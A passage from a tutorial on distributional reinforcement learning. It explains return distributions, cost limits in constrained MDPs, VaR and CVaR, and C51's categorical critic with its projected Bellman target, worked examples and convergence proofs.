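# Learning the distribution of rewards and costs in reinforcement learning: categorical critics, projected Bellman targets and safety constraints

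## What is a return distribution, and what does a cost limit ask of an agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward and enters a new situation, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Most methods predict the average total reward that follows each choice, whereas distributional reinforcement learning predicts the probability of each possible total. The same technique works for a second signal that measures damage or danger. The spread around the average often matters more for this signal, because an agent that causes little damage on average can still occasionally cause a disaster.

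### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s (for example, a robot's position and speed), takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the probability that it takes each action in each state, and the agent learns by changing π.

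The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less:

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 100.

Two runs of one policy from one state can produce different returns. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to three sources: chance in the transitions, chance in the rewards, and the policy's own random choices. The value function averages over all three. V(s) is the average return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. Bellman's equation links each such average to the next:

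Q(s, a) = E[ r + γQ(s′, a′) ]

Here E means "the average of", and a′ is the action that the policy picks in s′. The value now equals the average of the immediate reward plus the discounted value one step later. The agent can therefore learn before a run ends. After a single step, it can compare its old prediction with r + γQ(s′, a′) and move the prediction towards that number. The learned function that makes these predictions is the critic, and the policy trained using it is the actor.

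Gendron-Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *Going beyond average for reinforcement learning*, use a train journey of three five-minute segments to show what averaging leaves out. One day in five, the train breaks down and the journey takes 15 minutes longer. The average is 18 minutes, although every journey lasts either 15 or 30. With Bellman's equation, the predicted time remaining is 18 minutes at the first station, 13 at the second and, if the train is still running, 8 at the third. A distributional prediction keeps both cases at every station: 15, 10 and 5 minutes on a good day, and 30, 25 and 20 on a bad one. The three researchers concede that, in theory, averages are enough for a traveller who only wants the best average, but a traveller with a meeting in twenty minutes needs to know that the journey sometimes takes 30.

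The return distribution is the probability distribution of the return Z for a given state, action and policy. It satisfies a Bellman equation that uses the next state's entire return distribution instead of its average.

The idea is much older than deep learning. Jaquette (1973), in *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, ranked policies by the mean of the discounted return and broke ties by its higher moments, preferring the less variable of two policies with equal means. Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, derived formulae for the variance and the higher moments. Morimura and colleagues gave the recursion for the full distribution in 2010 and approximated that distribution by storing a collection of sample returns for each state.

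### Adding a cost and a limit

Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to be quick and avoid collisions. She could subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but she would have to guess a penalty large enough to prevent reckless driving and small enough that the robot still leaves the depot. A constrained Markov decision process lets her set a limit on collisions instead. The framework goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

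The model gains a cost signal c(s, a), for instance 1 at every collision and 0 otherwise. The cost return is the discounted sum of these costs, built exactly like the return. Write J(π) for the average return of policy π from the start, and J_c(π) for its average cost return. The agent's task is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call this the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning. They also report a result of Altman's that may surprise a newcomer: when the numbers of states and actions are finite, some optimal policy is the same at every time step, but it may have to act at random.

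For example, suppose the robot can take a shortcut, which earns 10 and has an average cost of 50, or a longer route, which earns 4 and has no cost. The limit on average cost is 25. If the robot always takes the same route, it must take the longer one and earn 4. If it tosses a coin to choose the route each time, it earns 7 on average and meets the limit exactly.

To find such a policy, most algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty and let the agent learn its size. They use the Lagrangian,

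L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

that is, reward minus λ times the amount by which cost exceeds the limit. The Lagrange multiplier λ is a weight that never falls below zero. For any fixed λ the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, since the term λd does not depend on the policy. After each round of training the algorithm adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

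with η a small step size. Cost above the limit raises λ, and cost below the limit lowers it.

In the robot's case, the shortcut is worth 10 − 50λ and the long route is worth 4, so the two tie at λ = 0.12. The robot takes the shortcut when λ is below 0.12, which exceeds the limit by 25 and pushes λ up. It takes the long route when λ is above 0.12, and λ gradually falls. λ therefore hovers around 0.12, and the robot may switch between the routes until its policy learns to mix them. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as a price, which fits this example because raising the limit by one unit would let the robot earn 0.12 more reward.

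The update needs J_c(π), which the agent has to estimate from experience using a cost critic. Errors in this estimate lead to errors in the penalty weight on cost.

A limit on the discounted cost return gives very little weight to collisions late in the run, so it does not limit the total number of collisions. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) sets γ = 1 in one of its safety formulations because, in many engineering problems, a future threat is as serious as a present one.

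### Two policies with the same average

Suppose two policies earn the same reward. Policy A has a cost return of 20 on every run. Policy B has a cost return of 0 with probability 0.9 and 200 with probability 0.1. Both average 20, so both satisfy a limit of 25 on the average cost return.

The Lagrangian cannot distinguish A from B because its cost term is λ(20 − 25) = −5λ for both, whatever the value of λ. If B earned even slightly more reward, the agent would choose B. Morimura and colleagues made the same complaint about rewards, that an agent maximising the expected return may accept rare but large losses.

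Whether this is a fault depends on what the cost stands for. If it is battery wear across a fleet of a thousand robots, the owner pays nearly the same under either policy, so the average is the right thing to limit. It clearly isn't if a cost of 200 means that the robot has hit someone. A designer could instead forbid any violation at any step, as with the torque limit of a robot arm that can be ruined by exceeding it once. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such hard constraints are difficult to learn, and that engineers often enforce them with an external filter that blocks unsafe actions. Limits on other features of the cost distribution fall between a limit on the average and a ban on every violation, and they need some definitions.

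### Quantiles, value at risk and CVaR

The cumulative distribution function F(z) is the probability that the cost return is at most z. For policy A, it jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 20. For policy B, it is 0 for z < 0, 0.9 for 0 ≤ z < 200, and 1 for z ≥ 200. The quantile at level τ is the smallest z for which F(z) ≥ τ. B's median, the quantile at level 0.5, is 0.

Value at risk (VaR), a term from finance, is a quantile of the cost. At level α it is the quantile at 1 − α, so VaR at level 0.1 is the smallest cost that the agent stays at or below in at least 90% of runs. (Chow and colleagues label the same quantity by its confidence level, 0.9.) It is 20 for policy A and 0 for policy B, because F(0) is 0.9 for B. By this measure the dangerous policy, B, looks safer than A, and its VaR would still be 0 if the rare accident cost two million instead of 200.

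Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, fixes this problem. At level α, it is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, meaning the highest costs or the lowest rewards. At α = 1, it equals the ordinary mean. Policy A's worst tenth of outcomes averages 20. Policy B's worst tenth consists entirely of accidents, so its CVaR at level 0.1 is 200. A limit of 25 on CVaR at this level would allow A and reject B, and some algorithms train agents under such a limit.

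| Cost return | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 60 |
| Probability of exceeding 25 | 0 | 0.1 |
| VaR at level 0.1 | 20 | 0 |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | 20 | 200 |
| CVaR at level 0.2 | 20 | 100 |

Many texts define CVaR as the average cost given that the cost is at least the value at risk. This works for smooth distributions but fails for policy B. Its value at risk is 0 and every outcome is at least 0, so the "tail average" is 20, the plain mean. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warn that the competing definitions can give different results where a distribution has jumps, and they identify a version that stays sound for any distribution. That version can count only part of the probability at a single value. B's CVaR at level 0.2 includes the whole 0.1 of probability at 200 and only 0.1 of the 0.9 at zero,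 which gives 100. This matters in practice because a critic that places probability on a fixed list of values always produces distributions with jumps.

Chow and colleagues use a formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, that handles jumps automatically. In the convention used here it reads

CVaR at level α = the minimum over ν of { ν + (1/α) E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ] },

where Z is now the cost return and ν is a trial threshold. Put in policy B with α = 0.1. For any ν between 0 and 200, only the accident exceeds the threshold, and the expression is ν + 10 × 0.1 × (200 − ν) = 200. Outside that range it is larger, so the minimum is 200, as it should be. The formula suits learning algorithms because the agent can adjust ν by small steps alongside its policy, without first sorting outcomes into a tail.

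CVaR also handles combined risks better than value at risk does. Suppose two robots follow policy B independently. Each has a value at risk of 0 at level 0.1, but both avoid an accident only 81% of the time, so the value at risk of their combined cost is 200. The CVaR of the combined cost is 220, well below 400, the sum of their separate CVaRs. Risk theorists call a measure coherent if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the risk of a combination never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. CVaR meets all of these conditions, but value at risk fails the one about combinations.

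### Chance is not ignorance

Policy B's accident happens in one run out of ten, however long the agent has trained. Researchers call this kind of randomness aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's own ignorance, which more experience does reduce. For example, an agent that has driven down a corridor only twice may have little idea what happens there.

A return distribution describes only the randomness of the return, not the agent's ignorance. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) stress this point in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the categorical method, although they called their object the "value distribution". *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) follows later authors in preferring "return distribution". A value is already an average over chance, so the spread of an agent's distribution over values can only express ignorance.

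Suppose the agent believes that policy B's accident rate is either 0.05 or 0.15, with equal odds. The average cost is then either 10 or 30, and the agent cannot tell whether the policy meets the limit of 25. Those two average costs, each with probability one half, form the value distribution. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the general method of sampling one plausible version of the environment, computing the return distribution in it, averaging that distribution to a single number, and repeating with other versions. After thousands of runs, the possible average costs would converge on 20, while individual runs would still cost 0 or 200.

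An agent can choose badly if it confuses the spread of an action's returns with its own uncertainty about the average return. In Thompson sampling, an exploration method, the agent draws one guess about each action's value from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest guess. As its beliefs sharpen, it stops trying poor actions. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that an agent that draws from a return distribution instead can make arbitrarily bad decisions. For example, one action might give a reward of 0 or 100 with equal probability, while another always gives 60. Half the time, the agent draws 100 for the first action and chooses it, even though its average reward is 10 lower. More data doesn't help, because the return distribution was correct from the start.

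An agent can estimate both kinds of uncertainty by keeping several plausible critics. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each critic predicts a set of quantiles of the return. Disagreement between critics about the same quantile measures ignorance. To measure chance, the method averages each quantile over the critics, then takes the variance of those averages. The paper proves that the spread of a single critic's quantiles is a biased estimate of the true randomness, because it includes errors from limited data.

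For costs, the bias can make a policy look safer than it is. Ten runs of policy B have a 35% chance of containing no accident. A critic fitted only to ten such runs would put all its probability on a cost of zero and would give a CVaR estimate of 0, when the true value is 200.

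## How does a categorical critic learn from a single transition?

A critic that predicts average returns learns by moving its old prediction towards r + γQ(s′, a′). A distributional critic does the same with distributions instead of averages. Its neural network therefore needs a way to represent a distribution, and the agent needs a way to measure how far apart two distributions are. The categorical method uses a fixed grid of possible returns for both.

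### The distributional Bellman equation

The return after taking action a in state s is the first reward plus the discounted return from the next state. With capital letters for random quantities, the distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γZ(S′, A′).

The small D means that the two sides have the same probability distribution.

The distributional Bellman operator, written 𝒯^π, turns this equation into a way of improving a guess. It starts from a guessed return distribution μ(s, a) for every state and action, and produces a new one. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form that, for a finite set of rewards, comes to

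(𝒯^π μ)(s, a) = Σ P(r, s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) · (f_r)#μ(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over every reward r, next state s′ and next action a′. The function f_r(z) = r + γz scales a return by the discount and shifts it by the reward. The symbol # means that each value z moves to f_r(z) and keeps its probability. The operator then mixes the moved distributions in proportion to how often each transition happens.

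For example, suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the agent is equally likely to reach a state where the return is always 0 or one where it is always 10. The new distribution gives 1 and 10 probability one half each. The ordinary Bellman equation gives only the average, 5.5.

An agent can rarely apply this operator exactly, because it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Rowland and colleagues list four approximations that turn it into a usable algorithm. The agent considers only a family of distributions it can store, uses one observed transition instead of averaging over all possible ones, projects the result back into the family, and takes a small gradient step towards the projected distribution.

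### Probabilities on a fixed grid

The algorithm in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* goes by the name C51. It represents every return distribution by N probabilities on N evenly spaced values, the atoms:

z_i = V_min + iΔz, for i = 0, …, N − 1, with Δz = (V_max − V_min)/(N − 1).

The atoms never move, so the critic only learns the probabilities. C51 has 51 atoms between −10 and 10, which puts them 0.4 apart.

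Its neural network is almost the same as that of DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games. DQN outputs one number for each action, its estimate of the average return. C51 outputs 51 numbers for each action, so a game with six actions needs 306 outputs instead of six. A softmax function turns the numbers x_0, …, x_{N−1} for one action into probabilities:

p_i(s, a) = exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j).

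The probabilities are always positive and add up to 1. The distribution can have several peaks, so it can represent a good outcome and a bad one separately. The agent can still compute the average return as Q(s, a) = Σ_i z_i p_i(s, a).

### From a transition to a target

Suppose the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in s′. To build a target, it must first choose an action for s′. C51 computes the average return of each action there and picks the action a* with the highest average, regardless of how spread out the returns are. If the aim is only to evaluate a given policy, the agent instead draws the next action from that policy, as Rowland and colleagues describe. *ES-C51* (2025) modifies the C51 update to follow Expected Sarsa, an older method that averages over all the actions a policy might take instead of using only the best one.

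The agent now takes the critic's distribution for (s′, a*) and moves each atom z_j to r + γz_j. If the new value lies outside the grid, the agent clips it to V_min or V_max. Otherwise the value usually falls between two atoms, and the agent splits its probability between them, giving the nearer atom the larger share. If y lies between z_i and z_{i+1}, the shares are

(z_{i+1} − y)/Δz for the lower atom and (y − z_i)/Δz for the upper one.

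These are the only shares for which the average of the two atoms is exactly y, so splitting never changes the mean. A single formula covers the whole procedure. The projected target puts on atom i the probability

m_i = Σ_j [ 1 − |clip(r + γz_j) − z_i| / Δz ]₀¹ · p_j(s′, a*),

where clip confines a value to the range from V_min to V_max, and the bracket with 0 and 1 confines its contents to the range from 0 to 1. The bracket equals 1 when the moved value lands exactly on atom i, and it falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring atoms. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Ensembles* (2020) uses the name Cramér projection for this step, after a measure of distance that the next section explains.

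Evaluating the formula for every pair of atoms takes about N² operations. The pseudocode below needs only about N, because each moved value affects at most two atoms.

```
input: s, a, r, s′, and γ (set to 0 if the episode has ended)

for each action b:
    Q(b) = Σ_i z_i p_i(s′, b)
a* = the action with the largest Q(b)

m_0, ..., m_{N−1} = 0
for j = 0, ..., N−1:
    y = min(max(r + γ z_j, V_min), V_max)    # move and clip
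    k = (y − V_min) / Δz                     # position on the grid
    l = floor(k)
    m_l = m_l + p_j(s′, a*) (1 − (k − l))
    if k > l:
        m_{l+1} = m_{l+1} + p_j(s′, a*) (k − l)

loss = − Σ_i m_i log p_i(s, a)
```

### A worked example

Suppose the grid has five atoms at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reward is 1 and the discount is 0.9. For the next state, the critic assigns probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to atoms 1, 2 and 3.

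| Next-state atom | Probability | Moves to | Goes to lower atom | Goes to upper atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.05 to atom 1 | 0.45 to atom 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.06 to atom 2 | 0.24 to atom 3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.06 to atom 3 | 0.14 to atom 4 |

Atom 2 receives 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.51, and atom 3 receives 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. The projected target has probabilities 0.05, 0.51, 0.30 and 0.14 on atoms 1 to 4, and zero on atom 0. Its mean is 0.05 + 1.02 + 0.90 + 0.56 = 2.53. This matches the ordinary Bellman equation, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 2.53, where 1.7 is the mean in the next state.

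The split raises the variance of the moved distribution from about 0.49 to 0.63, because it sends some probability further from the mean. Lecturers at MIT (2023) call this a diffusion error.

If the reward is 2 instead, the three atoms move to 2.9, 3.8 and 4.7. The last lies beyond the grid, so the agent clips it to 4. The target then has probability 0.05 on atom 2, 0.51 on atom 3 and 0.44 on atom 4. Its mean is 3.39, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation gives 2 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 3.53. The difference of 0.14 is the clipped probability, 0.2, times the 0.7 by which the value exceeded the top of the grid.

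The pseudocode that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos published in 2017 contains a slip that affects this second case. They round the grid position k down to l and up to u, then give the lower atom a share u − k and the upper atom a share k − l. When a value lands exactly on an atom, as every clipped value does, l and u both equal k, so both shares are zero and the probability is lost. In the example, 0.2 of the probability would be lost, and a critic trained on the remainder would settle on a mean of about 3.24 instead of 3.39. The programmers of PFRL, an open-source reinforcement-learning library, note in their code that they replaced the lower share with 1 − (k − l) for this reason, and the pseudocode above does the same.

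### Why the target has to return to the grid

The agent trains the critic to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another:

D_KL(m ‖ p) = Σ_i m_i log(m_i / p_i).

The divergence is infinite if the target puts probability on a value to which the critic gives none. Without projection, this happens almost every time. In the worked example, the moved values are 1.9, 2.8 and 3.7, and a critic with atoms at whole numbers gives each of them zero probability whatever its weights. The loss would stay infinite however the weights were adjusted, so the agent could not use it to choose an adjustment. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the two distributions must share one set of atoms before the agent can compute this loss.

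Once they do, the problem looks like ordinary classification, with atoms in place of categories. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy −Σ m_i log p_i minus a term that depends only on the target, so the agent can minimise the cross-entropy instead. The slope of this loss with respect to the network output x_i is p_i − m_i. Suppose the critic in the example currently gives each of the five atoms a probability of 0.2. The slopes are then 0.20, 0.15, −0.31, −0.10 and 0.06. A gradient step lowers the outputs for atoms 0, 1 and 4 and raises those for atoms 2 and 3. The loss starts at 1.61 and reaches its minimum of 1.13 when the critic matches the target exactly.

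Cross-entropy also works well with random individual transitions. It is linear in the target m, so averaging the loss over many transitions is the same as computing the loss once with the average target. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the critic predicts the average target. Because splitting and clipping treat each atom separately, this average equals the result of applying the full Bellman operator and then projecting.

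However, the KL divergence ignores the distances between atoms. If the target puts all its probability on atom 4, the loss is −log p₄, whether the critic puts the rest of its probability on atom 3 or on atom 0. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) adds that nobody has clearly shown that the KL loss, the projection and the softmax converge when combined.

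### Why not minimise the Wasserstein distance?

The agent usually sees one transition at a time, and averaging the Wasserstein distance over single transitions gives the wrong answer. In its simplest form, this distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a probability of 0.5 from 1.9 to 2, for example, contributes 0.05. The Wasserstein distance would otherwise be a better choice, because it stays finite when the two distributions have no values in common and so would need no projection. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* bases its theoretical analysis on this distance.

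Bellemare, Dabney and Munos show this with a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose the critic puts probability q on 0. Its distance from the true distribution is |q − 0.5|, which is smallest at the correct prediction, q = 0.5. But when the agent observes a 0, the distance from the critic to that single outcome is 1 − q, and when it observes a 1, the distance is q. The average of these two distances is 0.5 for every q, so the agent's updates cancel out on average and don't favor the correct prediction over any other.

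The result is worse when one outcome is rare. If the reward is 1 only a tenth of the time, the average distance is 0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q, which is smallest at q = 1. The critic would learn that the rare outcome never happens. For a cost like that of policy B in the previous section, where one run in ten ends in an accident, this is about the worst mistake a critic could make. Under the cross-entropy loss, the best q is 0.9, the true probability of the common outcome.

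The three researchers also compared the two losses on CliffWalk, a small grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and falling off a cliff gives −100. The policy followed a safe path but acted at random 10% of the time. They estimated the true return distributions from 10,000 simulated runs per state. When they trained on sampled transitions, the Wasserstein loss settled on distributions that matched the true ones poorly, and the size of the error varied between training runs. The categorical loss reproduced the variance much more accurately and also reduced the Wasserstein distance. Quantile critics, which a later section describes, reduce the Wasserstein distance with a different method that works with samples.

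### Frozen targets, final steps and longer look-ahead

The critic's own predictions supply the next-state probabilities, so every update to the network would also shift its targets. To limit this, C51 uses a target network, as DQN does. The target network is a copy of the critic whose weights stay fixed while the agent trains the original, and the agent replaces it with a fresh copy from time to time. The loss gradient passes only through the prediction p_i(s, a), never through the target. This method has barely changed since 2017. *Plasticine* (2025), a framework for studying how networks keep their ability to learn, describes the same softmax, projection, KL loss and target network.

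When a transition ends the episode, there is no next state, so the agent sets γ to 0 for that update and every atom moves to r. On the grid from 0 to 4, a final reward of 2.5 gives a target with probability one half on each of atoms 2 and 3. The critic learns the return distributions for these final transitions directly from observed rewards, and later updates carry this information back to earlier states.

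The rounding slip also affects the last transition of an episode. On C51's grid, a final reward of 0 lands exactly on the middle atom. In exact arithmetic, the published pseudocode would then drop the entire target, so the loss would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from that transition.

An agent can also wait for several rewards before it consults the critic. With an n-step target, each atom moves to

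r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}r_{t+n−1} + γⁿz_j,

and the clipping, splitting and loss stay as they were. News of a reward then travels back n steps in one update, and the agent projects once where it would otherwise have projected n times. The drawback is that the intermediate rewards come from stored actions, which the current policy might no longer take.

### How many atoms, over what range?

The designer must choose V_min, V_max and N before training starts. If the range is too narrow, clipping lowers high returns and raises low ones. In the worked example, a reward of 2 at every step forever would give a true return of 20, but the critic could never predict more than 4. If the range is too wide for N, the atoms lie far apart and the splitting blurs the distribution. A single split adds at most Δz²/4 to the variance, so spreading 51 atoms over a range of 100 instead of 20 raises that maximum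 from 0.04 to 1.

One way to set the range is to calculate the largest possible return. The experiments in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019), which include simulated lifting and stacking tasks, use 51 atoms from 0 to 100 with a discount of 0.99, and 100 is the discounted return from a reward of 1 at every step. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos chose the range for C51 by trial and error. They tried V_max values of 3, 10 and 100 on five games, with V_min = −V_max, and 10 worked best. They regard the range as an assumption about the task, since the critic treats all returns above V_max as equally good.

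A critic with two atoms can store only the mean. On a grid with atoms at 0 and 4, every distribution with a mean of 2.53 becomes a probability of 0.63 on the upper atom. More atoms capture more of the distribution's shape but slow training. With 51 atoms, C51 trained at about 75% of DQN's speed. A later section covers how the number of atoms affects game scores.

*A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that C51 is unsuitable for practical use because it needs many atoms and a new range whenever the size of the rewards changes. The criticism of the range is fair, since a designer who multiplies every reward by ten must also widen the grid, and gets no warning when a default range is wrong. For example, *c51* in Tianshou, another open-source library, still defaults to 51 atoms from −10 to 10, which would clip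 most returns in a task whose totals run to 100. But calling C51 unsuitable for practical use goes too far, because researchers have widely used categorical critics for robot control.

### Continuous actions

C51 compares the average returns of all available actions, which works for a game controller with a few buttons. A robot's motor commands can take any value within a range, so the agent cannot compare every action. Actor-critic methods avoid this comparison by training a second network, the actor, that outputs an action for each state.

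Barth-Maron, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients*, combined this approach with a categorical critic. Their algorithm, D4PG, builds on DDPG, an earlier method whose actor outputs a single action with no randomness. The critic receives both the state and the action as inputs and outputs the probabilities of the atoms. To build a target, the agent asks a frozen copy of the actor for the next action instead of searching for the best one. The moving, clipping, splitting and cross-entropy loss are the same as in C51. (Two formulas in the paper's appendix contain misprints: the cross-entropy lacks its logarithm, and one branch of the projection has z_i where it should have z.)

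The actor learns by following the slope of the critic's average return. If w stands for the actor's weights, the update direction is the average over stored states of

∇_w π_w(s) · Σ_i z_i ∇_a p_i(s, a), evaluated at a = π_w(s).

The sum measures how much the average return changes with a small change in the action, and the other factor converts this into changes to the actor's weights. Suppose that raising a motor's force by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.02 from atom 1 to atom 3. The average return rises by 0.04, so the slope is 0.4 and the update increases the force. The update would be the same if the change raised the average by 0.04 but also made the worst return more likely. *Sample-based Distributional Policy Gradient* (2020) points out that this rule follows from the ordinary one, because the value in the ordinary rule is the mean of the return distribution.

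D4PG also runs many copies of the actor in parallel to gather experience, uses five-step targets, and can replay surprising transitions more often than others (prioritised replay). Barth-Maron and colleagues removed the components one at a time to separate their effects. Replacing the categorical critic with an ordinary one hurt performance most on the hardest standard control tasks, such as making a simulated humanoid run, but made little difference on a robot arm task. On an obstacle course for a two-dimensional walker, the categorical critic helped more than any other component. Five-step targets beat one-step targets throughout, and the researchers describe them as arguably the biggest improvement overall. Prioritised replay added little once the critic was categorical.

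The D4PG experiments used 51 atoms for every task except an obstacle course for a three-dimensional humanoid, which used 101 to keep the resolution similar. In preliminary tests, a critic that used a mixture of Gaussians instead performed worse and was more sensitive to its settings. *Continuous Control Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that D4PG trains more slowly than DDPG because its final layers are larger and it must compute the projection.

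The same critic also works with actors that sample their actions from a policy. *Acme* (2020), a software framework for reinforcement-learning research, introduced DMPO, a distributional version of maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO). In MPO, the agent samples several actions from its policy, gives more weight to those with higher estimated value, and moves the policy towards the weighted sample while limiting how much it changes at once. DMPO uses the mean of the critic's predicted distribution as each action's estimated value and leaves the rest of the policy update almost unchanged.

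## Does the projected update converge, and how accurate is its answer?

A critic with projected targets learns partly from its own predictions, so those predictions might never converge. They might also converge to the wrong distributions, because every update moves probability onto the grid. Researchers have largely resolved both problems for the simplest case, in which the policy is fixed and a table stores a separate distribution for each state and action. The guarantees are weaker when the agent also improves its policy, and the proofs below do not cover C51, which uses a neural network.

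### Without a grid, every update shrinks the error

The distributional Bellman operator is a contraction if applying it to any two guesses at the return distributions multiplies the distance between them by at most some fixed factor below 1. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that exactly one guess, the fixed point, is unchanged by the operator, and that applying the operator repeatedly leads to it from any starting guess. The true return distributions satisfy the distributional Bellman equation, so they are the fixed point.

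Closeness here means the p-Wasserstein distance, for some p of at least 1:

W_p(μ, ν) = min ( E|X − Y|^p )^(1/p),

where X has distribution μ, Y has distribution ν, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing their outcomes. The distance in the previous section is the case p = 1, and a larger p gives more weight to long moves. The distance between two complete guesses is the largest W_p over all states and actions.

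Suppose the two guesses are at most a distance D apart, and their outcomes are paired as closely as possible for each next state and action. Adding the same reward to both members of a pair leaves the gap between them unchanged, and discounting multiplies it by γ. After these two steps, E|X − Y|^p is at most (γD)^p for each transition. The operator averages over the transitions with the same probabilities for both guesses, so the average is also at most (γD)^p and the new guesses are at most γD apart. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos published this result in 2017. At γ = 0.99, about 230 applications reduce the error tenfold.

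### A distance that suits the grid

C51 follows the operator with a projection, which can push distributions apart. In a small example from Rowland and colleagues, the only atoms are 0 and 1, and two certain returns, 1/4 and 3/4, are 0.5 apart in p-Wasserstein distance for every p. The projection splits each return between the atoms, placing probability 1/4 on the upper atom for the first return and 3/4 for the second. Half of the probability must then move a distance of 1, so the new distance is (1/2)^(1/p), which is 0.5 at p = 1 but 0.71 at p = 2. For p above 1, the 2017 proof therefore does not carry over to the algorithm that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos ran in their experiments.

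The contraction survives at p = 1, but the Cramér distance fits the projection better. Its square is

ℓ²(μ, ν) = ∫ (F_μ(x) − F_ν(x))² dx,

where F_μ and F_ν are the cumulative distribution functions. For two certain returns, ℓ² is simply the gap between them, so it has the same units as the return. In the example, the two functions first differ by 1 over a length of 0.5, which gives ℓ² = 0.5. After splitting, they differ by 0.5 over a length of 1, which gives 0.25. By this measure, the projection brings the two distributions closer.

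The projection never increases the Cramér distance between two distributions. A distribution on the grid has a cumulative function that is flat between atoms, and the flat line closest to a curve in squared error lies at the curve's average height. The nearest grid distribution therefore takes the average of the original cumulative function between each pair of neighbouring atoms. Rowland and colleagues proved that C51's splitting rule, which began as a heuristic, produces exactly this distribution. For a single value y between z_i and z_{i+1}, the cumulative function is 0 below y and 1 above it, so its average is (z_{i+1} − y)/Δz, which is the share that the rule gives to the lower atom. The rule is thus an orthogonal projection, which obeys Pythagoras's theorem and so never moves two distributions further apart.

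The operator itself shrinks the Cramér distance. Discounting compresses both cumulative functions horizontally, which multiplies ℓ² by γ, and adding a reward has no effect. Averaging over transitions cannot raise ℓ² above its largest value among those transitions, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Each projected update therefore multiplies ℓ by at most √γ, so the updates converge to a unique set of grid distributions.

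At γ = 0.99, √γ is about 0.995, so a tenfold reduction in the Cramér distance takes about 460 updates, instead of the 230 needed with a factor of γ. The count is higher because the Cramér distance scales as the square root of a length. It does not imply that the grid slows learning, since the projected operator still contracts by γ in W₁.

### The mean comes out right

If no value falls outside the grid, projection leaves the mean of every distribution unchanged. *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Achab, Alami and colleagues, 2023) points out that the means of a critic stored in a table therefore follow exactly the same path as the estimates of Q-learning, the standard method for learning averages, when the critic learns by mixing in its targets. This categorical critic settles on the correct mean, however coarse its grid, and only the shape of its distribution can be wrong.

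A more obvious projection, which moves each value to its nearest atom, would lose this property. For example, with a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 0.1 at every step, the true return is 10. If a critic on C51's grid starts with all its probability on 0, each update would shift that probability to 0.1 and then round it back to 0, so the prediction would never change. With splitting, a quarter of the probability moves to the atom at 0.4, so the mean rises to 0.1 and keeps climbing towards 10 with further updates.

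### Learning from one transition at a time

An agent that sees single transitions receives noisy targets, so it should move only part of the way towards each one. Rowland and colleagues analysed a mixture update:

new distribution = (1 − α) × old distribution + α × projected target,

with a step size α between 0 and 1. In the previous section's worked example, the critic gave each of five atoms a probability of 0.2, and the target was 0, 0.05, 0.51, 0.30 and 0.14. With α = 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.180, 0.185, 0.231, 0.210 and 0.194.

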